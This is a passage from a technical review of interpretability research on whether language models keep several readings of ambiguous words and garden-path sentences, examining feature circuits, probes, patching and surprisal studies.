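where v₁ and v₂ are vectors for the readings and p₁ and p₂ are their weights. Whether anyone can recover the parts from h depends on what else they know.

If researchers have measured v₁ and v₂ on clear sentences, they can calculate both weights as long as the two vectors don't lie along the same line. The vectors needn't be at right angles. Suppose each has length 1, their inner product is 0.5, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The inner product of h with v₁ is then 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, which is higher than the weight of 0.7 because v₂ contributes to it. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) calls this contribution cross-talk. The inner product of h with v₂ is 0.65, and solving the two equations together gives 0.7 and 0.3. The more similar the vectors are, the more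 a small error in h distorts the calculated weights.

If v₁ and v₂ are unknown, they can't be recovered from their average alone, because infinitely many pairs of vectors would produce it. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* addressed this by analysing all word vectors together. It looked for about 2,000 shared directions such that each word's vector could be described using at most five. For "tie", these included directions close to clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, though the last one or two directions for a word were often wrong. In a test of picking a word's true senses out of 20 candidates, 65% of the method's choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as non-native speakers of English. But the weights in these averages reflect how often each sense occurs in the training text, not which senses are possible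 in a particular sentence.

An average can also make a state that holds both readings look like one that holds neither. Yan and colleagues subtract the overall mean from their task vectors, which makes the vectors sum to zero. With two tasks, v₂ = −v₁, so an equal mixture is 0.5·v₁ − 0.5·v₁ = 0. A state with no information about the task would look the same. The persona weights of 1/3 at the start could therefore mean that the model treats the three personas as equally likely, or that it doesn't yet represent any of them.

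Separate subspaces avoid this problem. If each reading has its own set of dimensions, the activations can represent both readings by being active in both sets, or neither by being active in none. A researcher could erase one reading without damaging the other, and each subspace could hold details that matter only for its reading.

The best evidence that transformers form separate subspaces comes from cases where several facts are true at once, not from competing readings. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes that ran in parallel, with each token encoding the output of all five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained model's activations used about 11, and each process had its own subspace at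 nearly right angles to the others. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) likewise recovered separate beliefs about two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992.

Tracking ambiguities separately loses information when a prompt contains two that depend on each other. Suppose "He found a bat by the bank" has only two plausible readings, both equally likely: an animal by a river, or a club by a financial bank. A model that tracks the two words separately would store 50:50 for "bat" and 50:50 for "bank". It would store the same numbers if all four combinations were equally likely, so they wouldn't show which meanings go together. In the experiments with five processes, transformers first learned separate representations even when noise made them lossy, and added dimensions only later in training. A language model might similarly represent the meanings of each word but not the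 readings of the whole sentence.

### Do trained models preserve an average?

Language models distort averages of word vectors that researchers insert directly. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, replaced a word in a question about colour with a blend of three word vectors, for example half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". A model that preserved these proportions would answer red 50% of the time, green 25% and blue 25%. On average across several such blends, the model answered with the colour of the main component 99.5% of the time.

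Training made the distortion worse. On a scale where 1 means the blend survives to the last layer and 0 means a hard switch to its larger part, the trained Qwen3.5 models scored 0.63 at 0.8 billion parameters and 0.13 at 27 billion, while their untrained versions scored 0.82 and 0.61. The larger model distorted the blend more, the opposite of what happened on mixed tasks, perhaps because larger models are better at sorting an odd input into a familiar category.

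Even if the last layer perfectly preserved a weighted average of the two readings' activations, the model would give the wrong probabilities. Its output step would turn that average into a weighted geometric mean of the two sets of predictions, rescaled to sum to 1. For "adjusting", this is 0.01^0.7 × 0.20^0.3 ≈ 0.025 before rescaling, but the ideal value is the weighted arithmetic mean, 0.067. To predict correctly from a mixture, a model has to combine the two readings' predictions in earlier layers, not just average their final states.

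Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, studied models that reason with blends of words instead of single words. In QwQ-32B, a blend and its most probable word led to almost identical activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. They conclude that the model collapses the blend to one interpretation. However, the blends were on average only about as mixed as a 96:4 blend of two words, so the activations would have been similar even if the model had preserved the blend's proportions. The researchers also studied models that take their own last hidden state, instead of a blend, as the next input. Small models trained from scratch this way did show signs of keeping several possible next steps in one state.

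Blends of word vectors also differ from ambiguous words. "Bank" enters a model as a single vector, which training has adjusted to work for all the word's meanings. A vector halfway between "blood" and "grass" never occurred in training. So a model that can't preserve an artificial blend may still be able to represent two meanings of a real word.

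## Does a model keep both parses of a half-finished sentence?

In the unfinished sentence "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" may be the object of "signed", as in "After the politician signed the bill, the reporters left". It may also be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer". Most people expect the first structure, the object parse, and slow down at "was", which requires the second, the subject parse. Sentences like the second example are called garden path sentences, because the opening suggests one structure and the continuation requires another. Researchers can use them to test the mixture, commitment and neutral-state hypotheses on real words, at a point where both parses are still possible.

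### Serial and parallel accounts of human parsing

Psycholinguists have argued for decades about how many parses a reader keeps. On a serial account, the reader builds one parse at a time. At "bill" the reader has only the object parse, and "was" doesn't fit it. The reader then has to repair that parse or analyse the sentence again, which takes time.

In a parallel account, the reader keeps both parses and gives each a weight, say 0.96 for the object parse and 0.04 for the subject parse. "Was" moves most of the weight to the subject parse, and the delay reflects how unexpected the word was or how much weight moved. In intermediate accounts, the reader keeps several parses but drops the least likely ones, so the delay is long when a dropped parse turns out to be correct.

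All these accounts predict a delay at "was", so the delay alone doesn't distinguish them. For the same reason, a language model that assigns a low probability to "was" may have kept both parses or only one.

Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, estimated models' preferences between parses by sampling 100 continuations of each fragment from GPT-2 small and an older recurrent network, then classifying them with an automatic parser. For fragments like the one about the politician, about 3% of GPT-2's continuations and 4% of the recurrent network's followed the subject parse. The shares were 27% and 19% for fragments like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be the object of "knew" or the subject of a clause such as "the song was too long".

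Aina and Linzen conclude that the models track several parses at once, but varied continuations are compatible with all three hypotheses. When the prompt already included the word that rules out the object parse, about a quarter of GPT-2's continuations still added another main clause, as in "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned". GPT-2 apparently continued as if the opening clause were unfinished. Such continuations almost disappeared when the prompt had a comma after the first verb.

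*Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2022) examined hidden states instead of continuations. In "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches", a reader could briefly take "lit" as something the captive did. GPT-2's hidden states reflected this possibility even though its next-word probabilities did not. However, this comparison doesn't show which parses the hidden states contain.

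### Finding features for each parse

Hanna and Mueller looked for the parses themselves in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. They used 72 ambiguous fragments, 24 for each of three structures, and wrote two unambiguous versions of each by changing the verb. For example, "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the object parse, because "rejected" needs an object, while "After the politician arrived the bill" allows only the subject parse, because "arrived" can't take one.

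They measured which parse a model preferred by comparing the probabilities of two next tokens. After the "signed" fragments, a comma fits the object parse and "was" fits the subject parse. For the "knew" fragments, they used a full stop instead of the comma. Both models preferred the comma after "signed" fragments but "was" after "knew" fragments.

The second preference seems to conflict with GPT-2's behavior, since GPT-2 followed the object parse in about three quarters of its continuations. The measure may partly explain the difference, because "The guitarist knew the song" can continue on the object parse with many words besides a full stop, such as "very well". Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that two tokens are a rough measure. They dropped the third structure ("The woman brought the mail") from most of the analysis because Pythia gave neither token much probability.

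They then searched for sparse autoencoder features that influence the preference. A feature's effect is the change in the preference when the feature is set to zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every feature, and Pythia's autoencoders have 32,768 features each. They therefore estimated it as

effect ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

where a is the feature's activation, m is the difference between the two probabilities, and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a. This rate can vary as the activation falls to zero, so they averaged it over several values between a and 0. The features with effects above a threshold, together with the connections between them, make up a feature circuit. Hanna and Mueller labelled every feature in the circuits by hand.

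In the early layers, most features detected single words, such as "the". Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. These features pushed the output in the direction their labels suggest. For example, a feature for object nouns pushed it towards the object parse. Other features had no clear meaning or were active on almost all text.

To check how much of the model's behaviour a circuit explains, they ran the model with only the circuit's features and calculated

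faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the preference with all features set to zero. For this check, m is a difference in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference.

| Model | Fragments | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "signed" | 65 | 3.48 |
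| Pythia-70m | "knew" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "signed" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "knew" | 179 | 0.07 |

None of the circuits has a faithfulness close to 1. Pythia's "knew" circuit accounts for a fifth of the model's preference. Its "signed" circuit overshoots the preference by a factor of more than three, probably because it lacks many features that favour the object parse. A faithful circuit would need many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The labelled features can therefore show that the models have features for each parse, but the balance between the parses may differ between a circuit and the full model.

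### Reversing the preferred parse

Hanna and Mueller next clamped some of Pythia's features, fixing them at chosen values. In the "signed" fragments, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at the final noun. They set the features for the end of a clause to 2.0 at the verb and to 0 at the noun. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. In the "knew" fragments, they turned the subject features off and the object features on, and Pythia gave the full stop the higher probability. Clamping the same number of random features had no effect.

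The effect appeared both in the 24 fragments used for each circuit and in the larger benchmark they came from, which has about 7,950 sentences of each structure.

The reversal was less clean in Gemma. Clamping on the "knew" fragments lowered the probability of "was" to about one in a billion, but raised the probability of the full stop only from 0.000005 to 0.004. The full stop became the more likely of the two, but Gemma's top prediction was probably some other token.

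These results show that the features can control which parse the output follows, but not that both parses were present beforehand, because the researchers turned one group of features on while turning the other off. A more informative test would turn off only the object features. If "was" then became more probable, the subject parse may already have been there at a lower strength. The effect estimates come close to this test because they estimate what happens when one feature is set to zero. But they measure the difference between two probabilities, which can shrink because the comma becomes less likely while the probability of "was" stays the same.

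### Are the features for both parses active on the same sentence?

Hanna and Mueller measured how active the labelled features in Pythia's layers 3 to 5 were on the ambiguous fragments. For each parse, the features' average activation was between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of the features were active. Sparse autoencoder features are off on most inputs, so Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model explicitly represents both parses.

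However, these averages combine different sentences. Let p be the average share of object-parse features that are active, and q the average share of subject-parse features. On a sentence that activates only one group, the two shares add up to at most 1. On a sentence that activates both, they add up to at most 2. If s is the share of sentences that activate both groups, then

p + q ≤ 1 · (1 − s) + 2 · s = 1 + s

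and so s ≥ p + q − 1. If p and q are both 0.55, at least 10% of the sentences must activate both groups, which means three of 24. If both are just above 0.50, the guaranteed overlap is close to zero. The true overlap could also be 100%, since half of each group might be active on every sentence.

At the lower extreme, all the object features could be active on one half of the sentences and all the subject features on the other half, which would mean the model commits to one parse of each sentence.

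Such a clean split is unlikely for the "signed" fragments, since GPT-2 rarely followed the subject parse after fragments of this kind and Pythia favored the comma. If Pythia represented only one parse per sentence, the subject features should be inactive on most of these fragments, yet on average more than half of the features were active. Either both parses are active together, or these features are less specific than their labels.

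The clear versions could help decide between these possibilities. After "rejected", only the object parse is possible, so a feature specific to the subject parse should be inactive. If the subject features are as active after "rejected" as after "signed", their activity is not evidence of a second parse. Hanna and Mueller report no feature activations for the clear versions, and their appendices include no activations for individual sentences.

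The missing comparison would take little work because the code, models and autoencoders are public. It would need the activations of both groups at the final noun of each fragment and for its two clear versions. It should also include Gemma, because the averages come only from Pythia.

### Structural probes

Hanna and Mueller also used probes that predict grammatical relations. Each probe takes the vectors for two words and estimates the probability that one depends on the other. A dependency between "signed" and "bill" indicates the object parse, and no relation indicates the subject parse. The design comes from *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022), which interpreted GPT-2's behaviour as consistent with a parser that considers several parses and weights them by probability.

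In Pythia, the probes favoured the object parse for the "signed" fragments and the subject parse for the "knew" fragments, as the model's output had. They gave both parses moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probes worked poorly.

Unlike in the feature analysis, the researchers tested the probes on the clear versions too. The probes mostly favoured the correct parse, but they usually also gave some probability to the impossible one. They had particular trouble with fragments like "After the politician arrived the bill", which most writers would punctuate with a comma. Some of the probability they gave to the second parse of an ambiguous fragment may therefore be probe error. The published probabilities are also averages over sentences, so they leave open the same question as the feature averages.

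The features and the probes do not provide independent evidence. In layers 3 and 4, 35 to 45% of the circuit's features were also among the most influential for the probes. This makes it more likely that the probes detect something the model uses, but if those features are not specific enough, both results could be affected.

### A test based on similarity

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) assume in *Priors in Time* that a model has to store all valid parses until later words rule some out. They generated 50 garden path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb meaning "to crew", and 50 clear versions, such as "The sailors man the boat".

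Lubana and colleagues split Gemma 2 2B's activations into a component that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder that is new at each token. For each component, they compared the average vectors for the subject phrase ("The old"), the verb ("man") and the object phrase ("the boat"). In the predictable component, the similarities between these vectors were nearly the same for garden path sentences as for clear ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the predictable component captures what the model needs to parse garden path sentences.

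But a component without any information about the parse could give the same result. The experiment didn't test for the two parses separately, so it can't confirm its starting assumption. The activations at "The old man" are also identical in "The old man sat down", where "man" is a noun, so they can't encode that "man" will turn out to be a verb.

Standard sparse autoencoders instead grouped the words in a way that suggested the misleading parse. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders' assumption that the features at one token are independent of those at the others, rather than to the model committing to that parse. If they are right, the autoencoder features that Hanna and Mueller counted may also miss part of what the activations contain.

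### Do models reuse the parse to answer questions?

People often misremember garden path sentences. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", someone fed the chicken to the boy, yet many people answer "yes" when asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller wrote two questions for each sentence, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Pythia scored exactly 50%, while Gemma scored 83.3% on the "knew" sentences, 70.9% on the "signed" sentences and 73.0% on the third structure.

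The question was whether Gemma repairs its first parse or reanalyses the sentence. Repair would mean reusing the earlier features for subjects and objects. Reanalysis would mean ignoring them and starting again from more basic features, perhaps building new syntactic features later in the text.

The evidence supported neither. The question-answering circuits shared no features with the parsing circuit for the "knew" sentences, and only 0.2% of features for the "signed" sentences. Changing the parsing features hardly affected Gemma's accuracy. The most influential features in the question-answering circuits had little to do with syntax. Some made the answer "yes" more likely and were most active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

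The near-zero overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemma's parsing circuits reach a faithfulness of only 0.07 and 0.23. They leave out most of the features involved in parsing, and some of the missing features may well help to answer the questions. The accuracy figures are also coarse, because each structure had 48 questions and a single answer changes the score by about two percentage points. The largest changes were from 70.9% to 79.2% in one test (four answers) and from 70.9% to 60.4% in another (five answers). Both came from removing features found on a *different* structure.

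### Representing an ambiguity and recognising it

Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model represents an ambiguity if its activations contain both parses. To recognise it, the model also needs a mechanism that either registers that the parses exclude each other or chooses between them. Hanna and Mueller argue that a model has to recognise ambiguity to detect wordplay, for example, because the joke depends on there being two meanings. They conclude that their models represent ambiguities, but leave open whether the models also recognise them.

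A model could have active features for "the bill" as subject and as object, but no later computation that depends on both being active at once. Such a model might continue the sentence sensibly whatever came next, but it would have no internal cue to ask which structure the writer meant.

Researchers could look for recognition of the ambiguity by searching for features that respond when both parses are active but not when only one is. Hanna and Mueller did not test whether any connections in their circuits combine features in this way.

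### Does mild surprise mean that a model kept both parses?

Garden path sentences slow people down much more than language models' surprisal predicts. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word. In an experiment with 2,000 participants, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in "The girl fed the lamb was upset" than in a version with "who was" before "fed". GPT-2's surprisal over such words rises by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each bit goes with roughly 2 extra milliseconds of reading time, so the rise predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

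A possible explanation is that models keep more parses than people do. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* with recurrent neural network grammars. These models predict both the words and the parse of a sentence, so researchers can set the number of parses, k, that they keep. The models compute the probability of the next word by averaging over the k most likely parses, weighting each by its probability.

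Timkey and colleagues varied k from 1 to 1,000. If the explanation is right, surprise at "was" should grow as k falls, because the model is more likely to have dropped the correct parse.

The results only partly supported the prediction that garden path effects grow as a model keeps fewer parses. The effects were larger with two to ten parses than with hundreds, but they were smallest with a single parse. A search that keeps only one parse at each word often ends up with a poor one. When that happened, the disambiguating word fit badly in both the ambiguous and the clear version of the sentence, which left little difference between them.

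The predicted delays were far too short at every setting, even when the researchers removed every correct parse and kept only the garden-path ones. If the explanation were right, a fixed limit on the number of parses should also improve the predictions for ordinary sentences, but those predictions fit human reading times better with more parses.

A small calculation shows why dropping a parse adds so little. Suppose "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the object parse and 0.20 under the subject parse. With weights of 0.96 and 0.04, its overall probability is

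0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.20 ≈ 0.009

which is a surprisal of about 6.8 bits. A model with only the object parse would give it 0.001, or about 10 bits. The difference of 3.2 bits corresponds to about 6 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds would require a difference of 150 bits, which no realistic word probability could produce.

So modest surprisal at "was" is no evidence that a model kept the subject parse. But these grammars build explicit parses, so the experiment doesn't show how many parses an ordinary transformer keeps. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people also use another process, such as reanalysis, that word probabilities don't capture.

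Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose measuring how much a word changes the weights of the parses, instead of how probable the word is. In the calculation above, "was" raises the weight of the subject parse from 0.04 to about 0.89. The researchers trained a parser to give a probability distribution over parse trees before and after each word. The distance between the two distributions fitted human reading times on garden path sentences better than surprisal did. A parallel account can therefore allow for long delays if moving weight between parses causes them. But their parser was designed to produce a distribution over trees, so its success is not evidence about whether a language model's activations contain one.

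### Where the rejected parse remains

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) covers 24 open-weight models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, including the largest in this line of research. Ding tested what remains of the object parse after a later word has ruled it out. Ding gave the models a garden path sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and then measured whether they favoured the object parse in a new sentence with different words. The measure compared the probabilities of "While the nurse washed the baby" and "While the nurse washed, the baby".

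The missing comma in the first sentence could influence this by itself, and so could the verb. To correct for both, Ding used versions with a comma and versions with "slept", which can't take an object:

residue = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

Each term is the log-odds of the object parse in the new sentence. Averaged over 22 models, the residue was 0.72, so the garden path sentence roughly doubled the odds of the object parse. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really is the object.

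Ding then used activation patching to find where this influence comes from. In nine models, Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is clearly a subject. This left 37% of the residue on average, and almost none in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left the residue intact.

These results follow from the way transformers process text. "Ran" comes after "the deer", so it can't change the vectors there. The object parse therefore stays at the noun, and the corrected parse can appear only at later tokens. Once the sentence is finished, the context contains traces of both parses, even if no single token holds a mixture of them.

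It is still unclear whether the vectors at "the deer" also contained a weaker subject parse before "ran" appeared. In all 22 models, the residue was larger when the model had more strongly predicted an object after the verb. This gradual relation would be expected if the object parse had a weight. But it could also arise if the model committed to a single parse of each sentence, and committed to the object parse more often when it predicted an object more strongly.

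Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma separates parsing from answering questions, and Ding's results also support this. Like people, the models often answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after the garden path sentence. In the ten models that could answer the clear control questions, the sentences that produced more of these errors didn't produce a larger residue. Both measures were reliable, but the correlations between them ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. A wrong answer about a garden path sentence therefore doesn't reliably indicate how strongly the rejected parse still affects what the model writes next.

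## When does a model settle on one reading, and does it say so?

An ambiguous word such as "bank" allows a simpler test than a garden path sentence, because researchers can follow the word's vector from layer to layer and look for the layer where it settles on one meaning. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, did this in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used about 160 pairs of sentences in which a word has two unrelated meanings, such as a river bank and a bank that takes deposits, and about 90 pairs in which the meanings are related, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

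They compared the word's two vectors in every layer using two measures. The first was cosine distance, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The second used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much these probabilities differ between the two sentences.

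The table gives the distances for the unrelated meanings. Its last column comes from a patching experiment, in which the researchers moved the word's vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the source sentence.

| Model | Cosine distance (early, middle, late layers) | Match after a swap (early, middle, late layers) |
|---|---|---|
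| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

In all three models, the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer in the late ones. The predictions, however, differed most in the late layers. In GPT-2, their divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers preserve the difference in meaning, but in a form that cosine distance mostly doesn't capture.

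### Why the distance can shrink while the predictions diverge

Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, but predictions can depend on it. Suppose only two next words are possible, and the first word's logit is 2 higher than the second's in one sentence and 2 lower in the other. The divergence between the two predictions is then about 1.5. If both vectors become five times longer, the gaps between the logits grow to 10 and the divergence to about 10, while the cosine distance stays the same.

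The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth because every layer adds to it. Models cancel this growth by normalising the vector before the output step, but Scott and colleagues don't mention normalisation when they describe their projection, and their values suggest that they left it out. In natural logarithms, a divergence of 16.5 means that the tokens expected in one sentence are typically more than ten million times less probable in the other. Next-word predictions seldom differ that much, and the researchers' threshold for including a pair was only 0.5. Vector length may therefore account for part of the rise.

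The late fall in distance may not be specific to meaning either. As a control, the researchers also measured the distance for words that keep their meaning when a sentence is reordered, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the median distance for these words fell by 15% from the middle to the late layers (0.223 to 0.190). For words with two meanings, it fell by a similar 12% (0.546 to 0.482) and stayed roughly 2.5 times as large as for the control words.

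Some of that remaining difference is grammatical. In many pairs the word is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, as in "the grizzly bear" and "she couldn't bear". The control doesn't cover this, because "cat" is always a noun.

The swaps at late layers are also weak evidence. A model computes its prediction at a token from the last vector at that token, so replacing this vector shortly before the output step will almost certainly change the prediction. Swaps at the middle layers are more informative. They already changed between two thirds and four fifths of the top predictions, so much of the information that determines the next word is present well before the final layer. When the researchers zeroed one layer at a time, the three models lost the distinction in different ways, so this test gives no sign of a shared layer where the meaning is settled.

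### When later words stop reading the ambiguous one

A model can use a word's meaning to answer later questions as well as to predict the next word. Its answer depends on what the question's tokens can still get from the ambiguous word. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) tested this in Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model. A typical prompt has a cue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), then "I see a bank", and then a question about whether the bank is a geographical feature. The researchers also asked whether it is a financial institution and required both answers to be right, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Random sentences from Wikipedia made the task harder.

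Blocking attention to the cue in groups of five layers lowered accuracy when the blocked layers were early, but made no difference after about the halfway point. The model's eventual "yes" or "no" became readable at the last token with the logit lens at about layer 20, which is close to that halfway point. For questions of this kind, then, the model commits to a reading around the middle of the network.

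The vector at "bank" keeps changing after that. When Lepori and colleagues copied it from a later layer into an earlier one, the model answered more questions correctly. In some of the failures, the correct meaning had apparently formed at "bank" too late for the model to use it when processing the question. They tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any combination worked. This inflates the gain, but random noise helped far less under a similar search.

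A probe on a word's late layers may therefore find a reading that has no effect on a later answer. The swaps by Scott and colleagues don't contradict this, since they concern the prediction at the word itself.

### A sentence that leaves the meaning open

Both studies show how a model applies a meaning that the context determines, but not what it does when the context leaves the meaning open. Two of the homonym pairs accidentally come closer to testing this. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the word that determines the meaning comes after "pen". Since later words can't change earlier vectors, the two vectors for "pen" are identical in every layer. But they don't show whether the model leans towards one meaning, because there is no clear sentence for each meaning to compare them with.

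A proper test needs three kinds of opening for each word:

- The zoologist picked up the bat
- The cricketer picked up the bat
- The visitor picked up the bat

"Bat" is a noun after the same verb in all of them, and only the third leaves the meaning open. People should confirm this, and the model's own continuations should include both meanings. Let h_A be the average vector at "bat" over many openings that imply the animal, h_B the average over openings that imply the club, and h the vector in one open sentence. The position of h between the two is

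t = (h − h_A) · (h_B − h_A) / ‖h_B − h_A‖²

which is 0 for the animal and 1 for the club. If the values for single sentences gather near 0 and 1 from some layer onwards, the model has probably committed by that layer. If they stay near 0.5, the state could be a mixture or a neutral state.

An intervention could distinguish those two. The researchers would remove what is specific to the club meaning from the vector at "bat" in the first half of the layers, then ask the model whether the thing the visitor picked up was alive. If the vector is a mixture of both meanings, "yes" should become more probable. They would also need to test the effect of removing random directions, because any damage to the vector can shift a yes-or-no answer.

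### Features that respond to the word whatever it means

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that many sparse autoencoder features don't separate the meanings of a word. Checking whether a "river bank" feature is active may therefore not show which meaning of "bank" the model has settled on. They took sentences in which annotators had marked the sense of each word and compared each feature's average activation between two senses. They called a feature sense-blind if the averages differed by less than half the usual spread within a sense (a Cohen's d below 0.5).

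In GPT-2, 18 to 32% of the active features in a layer were sense-blind, and an autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same shares. In Pythia-410M, the range was 19 to 36%. One GPT-2 feature responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically generated label says it is for intensifying words about sound or scale.

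A feature that is active on "bank" in an ambiguous sentence is therefore evidence for the financial reading only if someone has checked that it is inactive when the context requires a river. The parse features that Hanna and Mueller found need the same check. Passing the threshold also doesn't show that the remaining 68 to 82% of features are specific to one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa called a single neuron sense-selective only if its Cohen's d was above 2, and fewer than 1% of neurons met this criterion.

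The share of sense-blind features may also be an underestimate, because some words had only five sentences per sense. With so few sentences, a feature that ignores meaning would exceed 0.5 by chance nearly half the time.

Some neurons in GPT-2 track meaning. A probe that used only the sense-selective neurons identified the correct sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for one that used only the sense-blind neurons. Removing the neurons selective for one sense made the model's predictions worse on sentences with that sense (perplexity rose by 2.62) and hardly changed them on sentences with the other (0.10). Removing the neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity on its sentences by only 0.55, which is weak evidence because removing random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64.

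Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that deeper layers and attention help distinguish the meanings of a word. A feature from an early layer is therefore especially unlikely to represent a particular reading.

### One reading in the output

A model could hold several readings internally and still write only one. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, asked models of that time to translate ambiguous sentences into logical formulas. For "The boy saw the man with the telescope", the boy uses the telescope to see in one formula, and someone has the telescope in another. The prompt showed how to translate each part but contained no ambiguous sentence.

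The researchers tested 200 sentences for each of five kinds of ambiguity and counted how often both formulas were among a model's five most probable outputs. Every model scored 0% on the telescope sentences and both kinds of scope ambiguity. The best result was 15%, from the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen on sentences like "the man drank and ate or swam". The smaller models often produced neither formula, which explains some of the zeros. But GPT-3.5 gave the instrument formula for nearly every telescope sentence, so it could do the task and still used only one reading. People agreed much less, with three annotators splitting between the readings on 38 of 80 sentences.

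The preference was easy to change. When the prompt contained ten solved examples, some for each reading, several models produced the two formulas in roughly the same proportions as the examples. Llama-13B never wrote a correct formula, but the relative probabilities it gave the two correct ones moved with the examples. Its average squared error was 0.04 to 0.06, somewhat better than the 0.10 a model would score by always giving each formula 50%. On pronouns, three of the four CodeGen models scored exactly 0.10 and the smallest scored 0.16, which is no evidence that they followed the examples.

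### Base and post-trained models

Post-training narrows the range of meanings in what models write. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured this with translations, because translating ambiguous Chinese into English often requires choosing one reading. They sampled 50 translations of each sentence, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all 50 mean the same thing. The table compares base models with their post-trained versions.

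| Model | Ambiguous: base | Ambiguous: post-trained | Clear: base | Clear: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.61 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.55 | 0.36 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.32 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.20 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

Mo and colleagues point out that the entropy gap between ambiguous and clear sentences shrinks after post-training, from 0.21–0.30 to 0.06–0.10, and conclude that post-training suppresses the uncertainty that ambiguity causes. It does, but it reduces the entropy of clear sentences about as much, by 71 to 77%. If ambiguity simply adds to the variation that clear sentences also have, the gap measures its contribution, which fell by 58 to 80%. In four of the five models, that contribution fell by a smaller percentage than the entropy of clear sentences. These results are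 not evidence that post-training suppresses second readings in particular.

Single phrases reveal more than the averages. One phrase can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". The Qwen2.5 7B base model gave the first meaning in 42% of its translations and the second in 40%, while the post-trained version gave the second every time. Each model's 50 runs start from the same prompt, so its activations before the first English word are the same in every run. The near-even split therefore means that the base model had not settled on a reading by the end of the prompt, and that the random sampling of words determined the meaning. In the post-trained model, the outcome was practically fixed before the first word was sampled.

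Post-training can change which reading a model prefers, as well as how often the model gives it. Another phrase can mean either a fully sealed parcel or all the sealed parcels. The Qwen3 14B base model gave the first meaning in 24% of its translations and the second in 70%. The post-trained version gave the first in 96% and the second in 4%.

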